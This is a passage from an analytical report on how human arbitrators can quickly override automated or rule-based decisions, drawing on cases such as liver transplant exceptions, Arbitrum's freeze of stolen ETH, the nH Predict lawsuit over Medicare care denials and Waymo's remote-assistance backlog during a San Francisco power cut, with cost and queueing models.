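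Since 2019 the National Liver Review Board has had the authority to give such patients a higher score. The board is made up of transplant professionals from hospitals around the country, with separate groups for adults with liver cancer, adults with other conditions, and children. A patient's hospital submits the request, and the system randomly assigns it to five reviewers.

If the board has not decided within 21 days, the patient receives the score that the hospital requested. Under the GDPR and Colorado's Act, by contrast, the refusal stays in force. Automatic approval gives the board a reason to meet its deadline and prevents patients from suffering indefinitely because of a backlog.

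Three weeks is still far too long for someone whose liver has suddenly failed, so such patients go into a separate category above the scored list. If another patient is equally urgent but does not meet the category's criteria, the hospital can immediately place the patient in it by exception. A committee of experts afterwards checks whether the hospital abused this power.

Every exception the board grants disadvantages someone else, because a liver that goes to one patient cannot go to another. In this, the board is more like the ambulance dispatcher than the housing official. It cannot simply grant an exception when in doubt, since doing so may move a patient it has never heard of further down the list.

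An exception meant to correct a harsh rule can overcorrect at the expense of others, as happened with liver transplants. The original rule treated liver cancer patients too harshly, but by 2015 those with exceptions were getting transplants more readily than many other patients on the list. The transplant network responded by making most of them wait six months before receiving their extra points.

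Eleven regional boards decided these requests before 2019, and similar patients could have different chances of approval depending on where they lived. The national board addresses this with common guidance and random assignment, but neither helps a patient whose hospital never submits a request. Patients cannot apply themselves, so they depend on a doctor to recognise that their case is unusual and do the paperwork.

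The network has also moved common exceptions into the rules. Patients with liver cancer who meet standard criteria now get their extra points without a vote, so the board can concentrate on unusual requests. In 2023 the network changed the MELD formula to correct a disadvantage for women. The old formula used creatinine, a waste product of muscle, to measure kidney function. Women have less muscle on average, so they received lower scores than equally ill men. Adding a few points to the formula was far more practical than asking the board to grant each affected woman an exception.

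### Arbitrum's Security Council

Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Holders of Arbitrum's token vote on its rules and elect a Security Council of 12 people. In an emergency, nine of the 12 can change the network's core programs without waiting for token holders to vote.

On 18 April 2026 someone stole tokens worth about $292 million from KelpDAO, a service built on Ethereum. The loss was 116,500 rsETH, tokens that represent deposits of ether, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Kelp's bridge, which moves tokens between networks, had accepted a fraudulent message. LayerZero, which supplied the bridge technology, blamed Kelp for relying on a single verifier, but Kelp replied that this was LayerZero's default setting. LayerZero's preliminary findings linked the attack to the North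 Korean hacking group Lazarus.

The bridge made a mistake because its software acted on false information, but Arbitrum's own software had no error to fix. Its rules let whoever holds the key to an account spend what is in it, so a transfer signed with the thief's key would have passed every check. The council had to decide whether to interfere with a rule that was working as written.

Arbitrum's Security Council chose to freeze 30,766 ETH, worth about $71 million, or roughly a quarter of what the thief had taken. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council temporarily added a function to one of the network's core programs that let the council act as though it were the thief. The council used the function to move the ETH to a holding address, then restored the original program. Only a later vote of token holders could release the money.

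The freeze happened at 11:26 pm US Eastern time on 20 April (03:26 UTC on 21 April), as The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports. Arbitrum's notice gives the same time on 21 April, but The Block had already published its article about the freeze at 12:26 am that day.

Nine members voted for it, the minimum required, according to index.vn, a minor news site. Griff Green, a council member, spoke of "countless hours of debates". Law enforcement had advised the council on the thief's identity, but the council's notice did not include the evidence or explain how members had weighed it.

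Most people who replied on Arbitrum's forum approved of the result, but several were uneasy about the power used to achieve it. One contributor, Robby Greenfield, pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any account, not only a thief's, and that only its own restraint prevented it from doing so again. Others asked who may request a freeze, what conditions justify one and how soon a vote must follow. Arbitrum had published no criteria. The law firm Travers Smith called the decision "surprising and perhaps controversial" in *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*.

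Greenfield also compared the council with Aave, a lending service that the same theft endangered. He wrote that Aave relied on votes by its token holders, which were too slow to change its risk settings before the damage spread. This is one participant's view, not a study, but it suggests that having no emergency council also carries risks.

Releasing the money was much harder than freezing it. On 25 April Aave Labs and others proposed using it to compensate people affected by the theft, and the proposal won 90.96% support in a preliminary vote of token holders, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). Bankless reported that the remaining steps would have taken about 35 more days.

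A lawyer, Charlie Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, had already served a restraining notice on Arbitrum's token holders on 1 May, on behalf of people to whom US courts had awarded damages against North Korea. His clients wanted to collect those damages from the ETH if North Korean hackers had taken it. The freeze that kept the ETH from the thief had also made it possible for creditors to claim it.

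On 8 May Judge Margaret Garnett allowed the token holders to vote on transferring the ETH to Aave LLC, an American company in the Aave group, but her restrictions would still apply after the transfer, as yyctrader reported in *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*. Three days later, Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026) put an amended proposal to the voters. It asked them to approve only the transfer of the ETH, which an elected council had put on hold. The vote could not settle who owned the money, and the proposal left it to the court to decide whether and when victims of the theft could benefit.

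The council used this power again on 30 October 2026 to freeze 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million Arbitrum tokens after a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets*. The vote on returning them had enough participants by 2 December to be valid. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported that even if the vote passed, the assets could not move for at least another 18 days. A court in Abu Dhabi had also issued an injunction.

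### Capture and favouritism

The main objection to emergency arbitration is that people with influence will capture it. A well-connected applicant gets a call returned, a large company gets its money frozen before it is lost, and everyone else is left with the automated decision. Software at least treats two people with identical records identically. John Selden complained that equity varied with the conscience of the chancellor, and the same complaint applies to any arbitrator who decides quickly and with few fixed criteria.

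Requiring several people to agree makes it harder to arrange a favour. Suppose one in ten qualified reviewers would favour an influential hospital. A single reviewer chosen at random would favour the hospital 10% of the time, but a majority of five randomly chosen reviewers would do so less than 1% of the time. Random assignment also prevents the hospital from choosing sympathetic reviewers.

A high threshold can also block justified action. If each of 12 council members has a 90% chance of being available and supporting a justified freeze, at least nine will do so 97% of the time. If each member's chance falls to 70%, that figure drops to 49%. Both calculations assume that members decide independently. If they shared an interest, such as protecting the price of a token they all own, a large panel would be a much weaker safeguard.

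Narrow scope limits what a captured arbitrator can do. The liver board can change one patient's priority but not the formula, and the Taxpayer Advocate cannot cancel a tax that Congress imposed. Both could still favour particular people within their scope. Scope offers less protection with Arbitrum's council, because each freeze covered only particular assets but the council's power to change core programs is almost unlimited. The strongest limit on the council is that it cannot decide by itself who gets the money.

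A narrow order can also have broad effects if nobody can carry it out precisely. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. This was an emergency order about a technology, not a review of someone's case, but an official trying to exempt one family from a benefits system could face the same difficulty.

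Letting an emergency power expire works well when the result is tolerable. Many liver exceptions last 90 days, after which the hospital must apply to extend them, so a favour does not continue unnoticed. If Arbitrum's freeze had expired automatically after 90 days and the ETH had returned to its previous address, the thief could have regained it by waiting. A hold on stolen assets therefore needs a deadline for the final ruling, with an extension if a court is still considering ownership. If a hold on a benefit cut lapses before the official rules, the claimant loses money because of the official's delay.

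Published reasons are the best defence against favouritism, because they let outsiders compare one case with another. Arbitrum published the transactions that carried out the freeze, which show what the council did but not why it intervened in this theft and not in others. The Commerce Department did worse. It never published its directive or disclosed a specific national-security finding, so nobody outside the government could judge whether it had treated Anthropic fairly.

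Publishing full reasons in tax and medical cases would expose private information, so an agency can instead publish short anonymous summaries and approval rates by region, income and type of representative. The summaries help applicants find precedents, and the rates can reveal patterns that no single decision would show. If applicants with lawyers won far more often than similar applicants without them, the agency would have reason to suspect that its procedure rewarded skill in presenting a request. The rates still omit people who never applied.

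Money can also influence an arbitrator after the decision. According to Coin Insider, Binance offered to cover the legal costs and liabilities of Security Council members, the Arbitrum Foundation and the company Offchain Labs arising from the October freeze and the release of the assets, with no cap or expiry date. The offer is understandable because few people would serve on a council if each freeze could bankrupt them, but a small investor who lost her savings could not make the same offer. If council members come to expect such offers, they will have a reason to act faster for large victims. The network could remove that incentive by insuring its council members on the same terms for every case.

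## How fast the human must act

Even an honest arbitrator with all the necessary powers can rule too late. A single official with a key can act sooner than a council of twelve but is easier to bribe, deceive or pressure. Whether the extra speed justifies the added risk depends on how quickly the harm builds up.

Elem and Talmon express this trade-off as a formula. They developed it for cryptocurrency systems, where thieves usually exploit flaws in the code, so their evidence mostly concerns what this report calls mistakes. But the formula includes only harm and cost, so it would apply equally to an unlawful rule or a valid rule that does needless damage.

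### Weighing speed against the cost of the power

The expected cost of an arrangement is

*K* + Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *p*<sub>*h*</sub> × (*T* × *r*<sub>*h*</sub> + *B*),

where the sum runs over every type of incident *h* that might occur in a given period, and:

- *K* is the standing cost of the power, which people bear even if nobody ever uses it. For example, they may trust a system less because someone could abuse the power to intervene.
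- *p*<sub>*h*</sub> is the probability of an incident of type *h*.
- *T* is the response time, from the start of the incident until someone contains it.
- *r*<sub>*h*</sub> is the damage rate while the incident continues.
- *B* is the collateral cost, meaning the disruption that the intervention causes to people who had nothing to do with the incident.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of one incident in the coming year, and any intervention would cause $0.2 million in collateral costs. A single key-holder responds in half an hour but has a standing cost of $0.5 million. A council takes an hour and a quarter and has a standing cost of $0.2 million. If the damage accrues at $2 million an hour, the key-holder's expected cost is 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.2) = $0.62 million.

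| Arrangement | Response time | Standing cost | Expected cost at $2 million an hour | Expected cost at $10 million an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-holder | 0.5 hours | $0.5 million | $0.62 million | $1.02 million |
| Council | 1.25 hours | $0.2 million | $0.47 million | $1.47 million |

The council is cheaper at the lower damage rate and the key-holder at the higher one. They cost the same at $4 million an hour, where the damage done during the council's extra 45 minutes offsets its lower standing cost. A three-day vote of all members with no standing cost would be cheaper than the council only at damage rates below about $28,000 an hour.

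Rare disasters can determine which arrangement is better. If nine incidents in ten cause damage at $2 million an hour and the tenth at $50 million, the average is $6.8 million an hour, and the key-holder is the better choice overall even though the council would be better for nine incidents in ten. Elem and Talmon found that fewer than 50 incidents accounted for about 80% of the losses that an intervention might have reduced, so an organisation that estimates its damage rate from a few quiet years will probably choose an arrangement that is too slow.

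Two of the terms are hard to specify. One is the collateral cost, which Elem and Talmon treat as a single shock, arguing that a three-hour pause is not three times as disruptive as a one-hour pause. That may be reasonable for a short freeze, but a hold on a benefit cut costs the agency another payment every week. They are also inconsistent, since they later calculate the same term from the value of trading per minute, which would make it grow with the length of the pause.

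Elem and Talmon calculate the standing cost by multiplying a system's market value by a discount for distrust, then adjusting the result for public opinion. Software scored 271 forum and social-media posts from −1 (hostile) to +1 (favourable). The average was +0.028, which would reduce the standing cost by less than 3%. The scores measure how people wrote about interventions and cannot show that a friendlier community gives a system a higher market value. They advise readers to use these two costs as aids to thinking, because a designer cannot estimate either with much confidence.

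A welfare agency would have the same difficulty. It could work out the salary of an official on call at weekends, but not the harm from favours the official might do for friends. The agency could still use the formula to find out what a decision depends on. If having a key-holder is the better choice at every plausible standing cost, the agency need not settle the exact figure.

### How long interventions took

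Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and judged that an emergency power could in theory have helped in 601 of them. People used such a power in 130. For 52 of those, the researchers could verify the timing, the outcome and who had acted.

Key-holders contained the damage in a median of about 30 minutes and councils in about 60 to 90 minutes. Votes took days to weeks. Gnosis Chain, for example, needed about 30 days to change its software after the Balancer theft.

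These times start at the first credible alert, so they exclude any time before someone noticed the problem. Thieves took $625 million from the Ronin network in March 2022, and nobody noticed for six days. A key-holder who could respond within 30 minutes would have made little difference. For a benefit claimant, the equivalent period runs from the refusal until a complaint, a caseworker or an automatic trigger brings the case to an arbitrator.

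The 52 cases are also the best-documented ones rather than a random sample, and individual councils can be much slower than the median. Arbitrum's council, for example, froze the stolen KelpDAO funds more than two days after the theft.

Some voting systems impose a delay even when everyone agrees. Cardano, another blockchain, divides time into five-day periods, and a successful vote takes effect only when a period ends (Talmon and Elem, 2026, *Cardano's Voltaire Governance*). A vote that succeeded at a random moment would therefore wait another two and a half days on average. The fixed periods make votes simpler to count, but a delay of up to five days, which hardly matters for an amendment to the network's constitution, would matter a great deal during a theft.

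An organisation can combine a fast emergency power with a slower one that needs several people to agree. Elem and Talmon describe Liqwid, a lending service whose core team can halt its markets with a single signature if its price data fails. The proposal that created this power allowed 5 to 15 minutes for its use. A separate group of guardians can also pause the service, but several of them must agree. This limits what one person can do alone while still letting the organisation respond to some emergencies without a meeting.

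Other attacks happen too fast for any human to stop. In a flash-loan attack, the thief borrows money, uses it to exploit a flaw and repays the loan within a single transaction. Developers can instead list forbidden outcomes and have the network reject any transaction that would produce one. The Linea network adopted such a system in January 2026. It reduces the response time to zero, but it is another formal check that stops only the outcomes somebody thought to forbid.

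### Why the success rates do not rank the arrangements

Elem and Talmon also report success rates of 38.0% for key-holders, 54.4% for councils and 87.8% for votes. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that votes, the slowest arrangement, work best.

These percentages are averages of a score given to each case, not the share of interventions that succeeded. The five votes scored 100%, 100%, 100%, 73% and 66%, which average 87.8%. The 73% was for the Cetus theft, where the validators froze about 74% of the $220 million stolen, so the score seems to measure roughly the share of the money that people saved.

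That freeze had already kept the money from the thief when the vote began, and Gnosis Chain had likewise frozen assets before its members voted to recover them. Voting on frozen assets and stopping a theft in progress are both necessary, but the votes took place after the emergency, so their record is not comparable with that of a key-holder who must act during one.

The samples are also very small, with 38 cases for key-holders, nine for councils and five for votes. One more vote that saved nothing would reduce the success rate for votes from 87.8% to 73.2%. The researchers had previously counted some cases too loosely as collective decisions, and moved two of them to other categories after a reviewer questioned the success rate for votes.

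People may also hold a vote mainly when they expect to recover something. If a thief has emptied an account and disappeared, there may be nothing to vote on, and the failure will count against whoever tried to stop the theft. A fair comparison would need similar incidents handled under different arrangements, which these data do not contain.

Speed does not guarantee success. During the Balancer theft, Sonic Labs froze suspected accounts within two hours. The freeze blocked direct transfers, but the thief had another way to authorise payments from the frozen account, and 78.5% of the money was lost. An official who suspends a benefit cut in one database could similarly fail if a second system still issues an eviction notice.

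### Harm that arrives on a date

The formula assumes that harm grows steadily until someone responds, but harm to a person often comes all at once, such as on the day a hospital discharges a patient or a landlord evicts a tenant. Even if an arbitrator is fast on average, a ruling that would have saved a tenant's home the day before an eviction may be of little use the day after.

Suppose an eviction three days from now would do harm equivalent to £9,000, and an official takes five days on average to rule. Dividing £9,000 by three days gives an apparent damage rate of £3,000 a day, and multiplying that by five days gives an expected loss of £15,000. This is wrong because the tenant can lose the home only once, so the loss cannot exceed £9,000.

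The useful quantity is the probability that the ruling arrives before the date. If *T* is the response time, *D* the time until the harm and *H* its size, the expected harm is

*H* × *P*(*T* > *D*).

To calculate this, the arbitrator needs to know how response times vary as well as their average. A simple assumption is that an undecided case always has the same chance of getting a ruling in the next hour, however long it has waited. Response times then follow an exponential distribution, and the chance of a ruling in time is

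*P*(*T* ≤ *D*) = 1 − *e*<sup>−*D*/*μ*</sup>,

where *μ* is the average response time. With an average of five days and a deadline of three, this is 1 − *e*<sup>−0.6</sup>, or about 45%. The tenant would probably lose her home before the ruling, and her expected harm is about £4,900.

Halving the average decision time to two and a half days would raise the chance of ruling on time to 70%. Reaching 95% would require an average of one day. An arbitrator who wants to meet nearly every deadline must therefore usually rule well before it.

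Average decision time alone can be misleading. An office that takes exactly five days on every case would never meet a three-day deadline. An office that decides 60% of its cases in one day and the rest in 11 days also averages five days, but it would meet that deadline 60% of the time. If the quick cases are the ones with the nearest deadlines, it could meet more than 60% of its deadlines.

Patients who appealed against a Medicare Advantage insurer's refusal to pay for admission to a nursing facility waited six days on average for a decision, and 17% waited ten days or more, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. LeadingAge represents non-profit care providers, but the figures come from the health department's inspector general. If waits followed an exponential distribution with an average of six days, 19% would last ten days or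 more, which is close to the observed 17%, and only 39% of patients would have an answer within three days. The three-day estimate is weakly supported, because the distribution has been checked only against long waits and insurers may decide very few appeals on the first day or two.

The Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* explains that patients refused admission to a nursing facility often wait in hospital. Their harm grows by the day because they miss rehabilitation and many pay a share of the cost of each extra day, as KFF points out. A damage rate describes their situation fairly well, but poorly describes that of someone already in a nursing facility whose insurer will stop paying on a set date.

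Many people face both kinds of harm. A tenant whose housing benefit stops may skip meals every day and lose her home at the end of the month. Her expected loss is the total daily damage until the ruling, plus *H* × *P*(*T* > *D*) for the eviction. A quick partial payment would reduce the daily damage, but only a hold or a ruling before the end of the month would prevent the eviction.

If an official can put the eviction on hold within hours, a ruling that takes five days is no longer too slow, because only the hold has to come before the eviction date.

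### Deadlines in existing procedures

Several procedures already require fast rulings from humans. US stock exchanges can cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, such as those made when a broker types the wrong price. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. The International Chamber of Commerce appoints emergency arbitrators for companies that cannot wait for a full arbitration panel.

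| Procedure | Who can start it | Time allowed for a ruling | Does the original decision wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expedited Medicare Advantage appeal | The patient or a doctor | 72 hours after the request, extendable by up to 14 days | No |
| Medicare fast-track appeal when nursing-facility cover is ending | The patient | For Medicare Advantage, generally by the date cover ends | No |
| Clearly erroneous trades on US stock exchanges | A broker, normally within 30 minutes of the trade | Generally 30 minutes after the request, and before the next day's trading at the latest | In effect, because payment is normally due the next business day |
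| Meta's Oversight Board, expedited cases | The Board, after an appeal from a user or a referral from Meta | From 48 hours to 30 days after the Board accepts the case | No |
| ICC emergency arbitrator, 2021 rules | A company whose contract provides for ICC arbitration | 15 days after the arbitrator receives the file | No |

Exchange officials have the shortest deadline and the simplest question to answer. They mainly compare the price of a trade with a reference price, using limits set in advance. A doctor deciding whether a patient can safely go home has to consider much more. The short deadline also suits how quickly the damage grows, because traders cannot tell what they own until they know whether a trade will stand, and prices keep moving while they wait.

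A patient's 72 hours begin with the request, but the Oversight Board's 48 hours begin only when it accepts a case. In December 2023 the Board announced and decided its first two expedited cases within 12 days. One concerned a video of the aftermath of a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Meta's software had removed the video from Instagram in November and then rejected the user's appeal, with no human review at either step. The removal was a mistake, since Meta's policy allowed such footage with a warning. Meta restored the video behind a warning screen after the Board took up the case. For a video of current events, a delay of several weeks can cause most of the harm that a permanent removal would.

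ICC arbitrators are slower still, taking fifteen days, and an application costs US$40,000. They decide whether to preserve a situation until a full panel can hear the dispute, so their orders resemble a hold more than a ruling on the merits. A hold that takes fifteen days would come too late to help most patients and tenants, though it may suit two companies in a dispute over a factory.

Only the fast-track appeal ties the ruling to the date the harm will occur. The insurer must normally give notice at least two days before cover ends, and the patient has until noon on the day before it ends to appeal. A patient notified on Monday that cover will end on Wednesday therefore has until noon on Tuesday. This deadline is sensible for the reviewer but harsh for a patient who is confused, heavily medicated or without relatives nearby.

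Most of these procedures exist to correct mistakes or enforce existing rights. The Oversight Board, however, also applies human-rights standards, so it can overturn a removal that followed Meta's rules. When a valid rule excludes a patient, a 72-hour appeal speeds up the decision but usually doesn't change the outcome.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

The lawsuit *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* shows how long after the harm a final ruling can come. It concerns nH Predict, a program made by naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth. The program compares a patient with about six million others in a database to estimate how many days of care they will need, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

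Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. His estate and others sued in November 2023, claiming that UnitedHealth had used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors to cut off payment.

UnitedHealth denies this. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health-services business, said the program is a guide to the help a patient may need and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. No court has decided who is right. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins expressly deferred the question of whether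 UnitedHealth used the program to make coverage decisions.

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate also comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Even if both figures are accurate, the reversal rate among so few appeals is not the program's error rate.

The HHS Office of Inspector General similarly found that insurers reversed 97% of the appealed naviHealth nursing-facility refusals in its June 2024 sample. Those cases were about admission, whereas Lokken's insurer stopped paying partway through a stay. The inspector general also did not test nH Predict, so the figure is a good reason to examine naviHealth's refusals more closely but does not establish that the program caused them.

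Elkins also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth introduced the contractor and the program together, the increase alone doesn't show which was responsible. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the program's estimate, and that staff who missed it could be disciplined. If the court confirms this, it will be strong evidence that employees had little freedom to depart from the program, even if a doctor signed every refusal.

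UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the remaining claims in the case allege that the company broke that promise. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue, and he later limited the contract claims to the terms of those documents. In this report's terms, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth misapplied its own rules. A patient would have no claim under this theory if a doctor had correctly found them ineligible and they then came to serious harm at home.

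UnitedHealth Group argued in *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that patients had to complete Medicare's appeals process before going to court. Judge Tunheim agreed that the law normally requires this and that no plaintiff had done it. According to Snowbeck's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, he excused them on the grounds that they had suffered irreparable injury and further appeals would be futile. Judges generally assume at that stage of a case that the complaint's factual claims are true, so his ruling does not establish that UnitedHealth injured anyone.

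The court process has been slow too. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and said the case should be ready for trial by about 6 December 2027. Both dates may slip, because on 1 September she gave the plaintiffs another month to name their experts and told the parties to propose changes to the other deadlines (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). She also let UnitedHealth add the filed-rate doctrine as a defence, as requested in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026). The doctrine generally stops courts from altering the effect of prices that a regulator has approved.

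A trial in December 2027 would begin more than five years after Lokken's cover ended. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) lists two other plaintiffs, Carol Clemens and William Hull, as suing in their own names. By August 2026 both had died and their estates had replaced them. The court papers do not connect their deaths with UnitedHealth's decisions, but neither can now benefit from a ruling.

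HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that families in the named cases paid about $220,000 for care. A court can order an insurer to repay that money with interest. For the Lokkens, who could pay, the loss grew with each bill, as in Elem and Talmon's formula. A family without savings would have faced the harm on the day coverage ended, and damages awarded years later cannot replace rehabilitation a patient never received.

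Patients can use the fast-track appeal, but they may need it more than once in a stay. LeadingAge reports that nursing facilities submit two to four further requests to continue care in an average stay. If an insurer wrongly refuses three of these requests, the patient must win a reversal before cover ends each time to avoid a gap. With an independent 90% chance of doing so each time, the chance of getting through the whole stay without a gap is about 73%.

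Medicare already uses a hold in a closely related situation. A hospital patient who appeals a discharge on time generally pays only the usual charges for the extra days until noon on the day after the reviewer rules. In a nursing facility, coverage ends on the date in the notice unless the reviewer has already reversed the decision, so if the reviewer is late, the patient has to leave or risk the bill. If the hospital rule also applied to nursing facilities, insurers would pay for some extra days of care for patients who go on to lose their appeals, but patients would not lose coverage just because a reviewer was late.

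## How many urgent cases the staff can handle

Whether reviewers can meet a deadline for urgent cases depends on how fast cases arrive compared with how fast the staff can settle them. Medicare's 72-hour limit on urgent appeals stays the same however many patients appeal in a given week. If a legislature shortens such a limit without funding more reviewers, the reviewers will miss it more often.

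### Why cases wait before the staff are fully busy

Suppose ten arbitrators each settle three urgent cases an hour, and 27 cases arrive in an average hour. Although the office can settle 30 cases an hour, about two thirds of the cases will have to wait. The average wait, including cases that go straight to an arbitrator, is about 13 minutes.

Utilisation, the share of staff time spent on cases, is 27/30 here, or 90%. Cases still wait because they arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. In a quiet quarter of an hour several arbitrators have nothing to do, and they cannot save that time for the next busy period.

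The standard model of such an office is the M/M/c queue. The first M means that cases arrive at random and independently of one another, the second that handling times vary at random (following the exponential distribution), and *c* is the number of arbitrators. Let *λ* be the number of cases arriving per hour, *μ* the number one arbitrator settles per hour, *a* = *λ*/*μ*, and *ρ* = *λ*/(*cμ*) the utilisation. The probability that a new case has to wait is

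*P* = *A* / (*S* + *A*),

where *A* = *a*<sup>*c*</sup> / (*c*! × (1 − *ρ*)) and *S* is the sum of *a*<sup>*k*</sup>/*k*! for every *k* from 0 to *c* − 1. In the example *a* is 9, *A* is about 9,609 and *S* about 4,760, so *P* is 0.67. The average wait is *P* / (*cμ* − *λ*), which gives 0.67 / (30 − 27) = 0.22 hours, or 13 minutes.

The denominator of that last fraction is the office's spare capacity, which is only three cases an hour, so a slight rise in arrivals has a large effect.

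| Cases per hour | Utilisation | Cases that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 80% | 41% | 4 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 67% | 13 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 88% | 53 minutes |

Two more cases an hour quadruple the wait, even if both are false flags. A 53-minute wait is trivial for most benefit claimants, but it would have used up nearly all the time that Joe Bugajski, the asthma patient whose dose did not arrive, thought his doctors had.

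### When one cause produces all the cases

Suppose that arrivals rise to 60 an hour for two hours. The office settles 30 an hour, so a backlog of 60 cases builds up. Arrivals then return to 27 an hour, which leaves spare capacity for three cases an hour, and the backlog takes 20 hours to clear. Of the 660 cases that arrive during those 22 hours, 540 arrive after the surge has ended. The surge delays the 660 cases by about an hour each on average.

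Under the M/M/c model, this surge would be practically impossible. If cases arrived independently at an average of 27 an hour, an hour with 60 or more would occur about once in 3,700 years. An agency that planned its staffing from ordinary weeks would therefore feel quite safe.

Automated decisions can harm many people at once because the same software applies a changed rule or faulty database to everyone. A caseworker who misreads a new regulation harms only her own clients, and her colleagues may read it correctly. After South Africa changed its grant regulations in 2022, approvals fell by 5.3 million in a month. If one in a thousand of those people had sought an urgent ruling, the ten arbitrators, working around the clock, would have needed 74 days to clear the extra cases with their spare capacity.

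When many cases have the same cause, one remedy can sometimes cover them all, such as an order that suspends every refusal based on a faulty database. This works less well for decisions that are formally correct but harmful, because someone has to find out how the rule affects each person.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many cars needed confirmation at the same time.

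Waymo (2026) told the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The cars coped for the first few hours. At about 5 pm their requests rose well above the usual volume, replies slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after more than 96% of these the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. The figure is for stops rather than cars, although the county transportation authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice the number in the area.

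Emergency workers trying to get the cars moved also had to wait. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), 911 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. The calls averaged five minutes, but one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The dispatchers had little time to spare, because the outage had raised the number of 911 calls by about 40%. A stopped Waymo also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

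Reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. This is consistent with a backlog that continued after the surge in cases ended, but the city's records are incomplete, and SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo's representative told the regulator at a conference in January that cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances".

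Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The cars were making decisions about junctions rather than people, but of the three kinds of failure, this case is closest to a valid rule that did harm when correctly applied. Waiting for a human was in effect an automatic hold whose fallback state was a car stopped in the road.

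There had been a warning in June 2025. According to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls to the hotline during an emergency, totaling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. The alert could have helped a good deal by letting the company act before the queue grew long. Asking less often shortens the queue by removing some of the human checks. That may be reasonable, because Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But whether the checks were needed depends on how often a remote worker told a car to stay put, and Waymo's account of the outage doesn't include that figure.

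At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had also given hotline staff more training and introduced a form of triage. According to SFCTA, it declined to disclose its ratio of remote workers to cars or say when it would add capacity. Without that ratio, outsiders cannot estimate its utilisation or tell whether it would handle the next outage better.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. The rules also set training and licensing standards for remote staff, as Transport Topics' *California Clears Way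 for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* explains. A 30-second limit would have spared the dispatcher most of her 53 minutes on the phone, but it would have helped the ambulance less unless the person answering could find someone free to move the car.

### How a review becomes a signature

The queue model assumes that arbitrators take an average of 20 minutes per case however many are waiting, but real reviewers can hurry. To keep up with 60 cases an hour, the ten arbitrators would have to spend an average of ten minutes on each. Waiting times would then be short, but the reviews would be worse.

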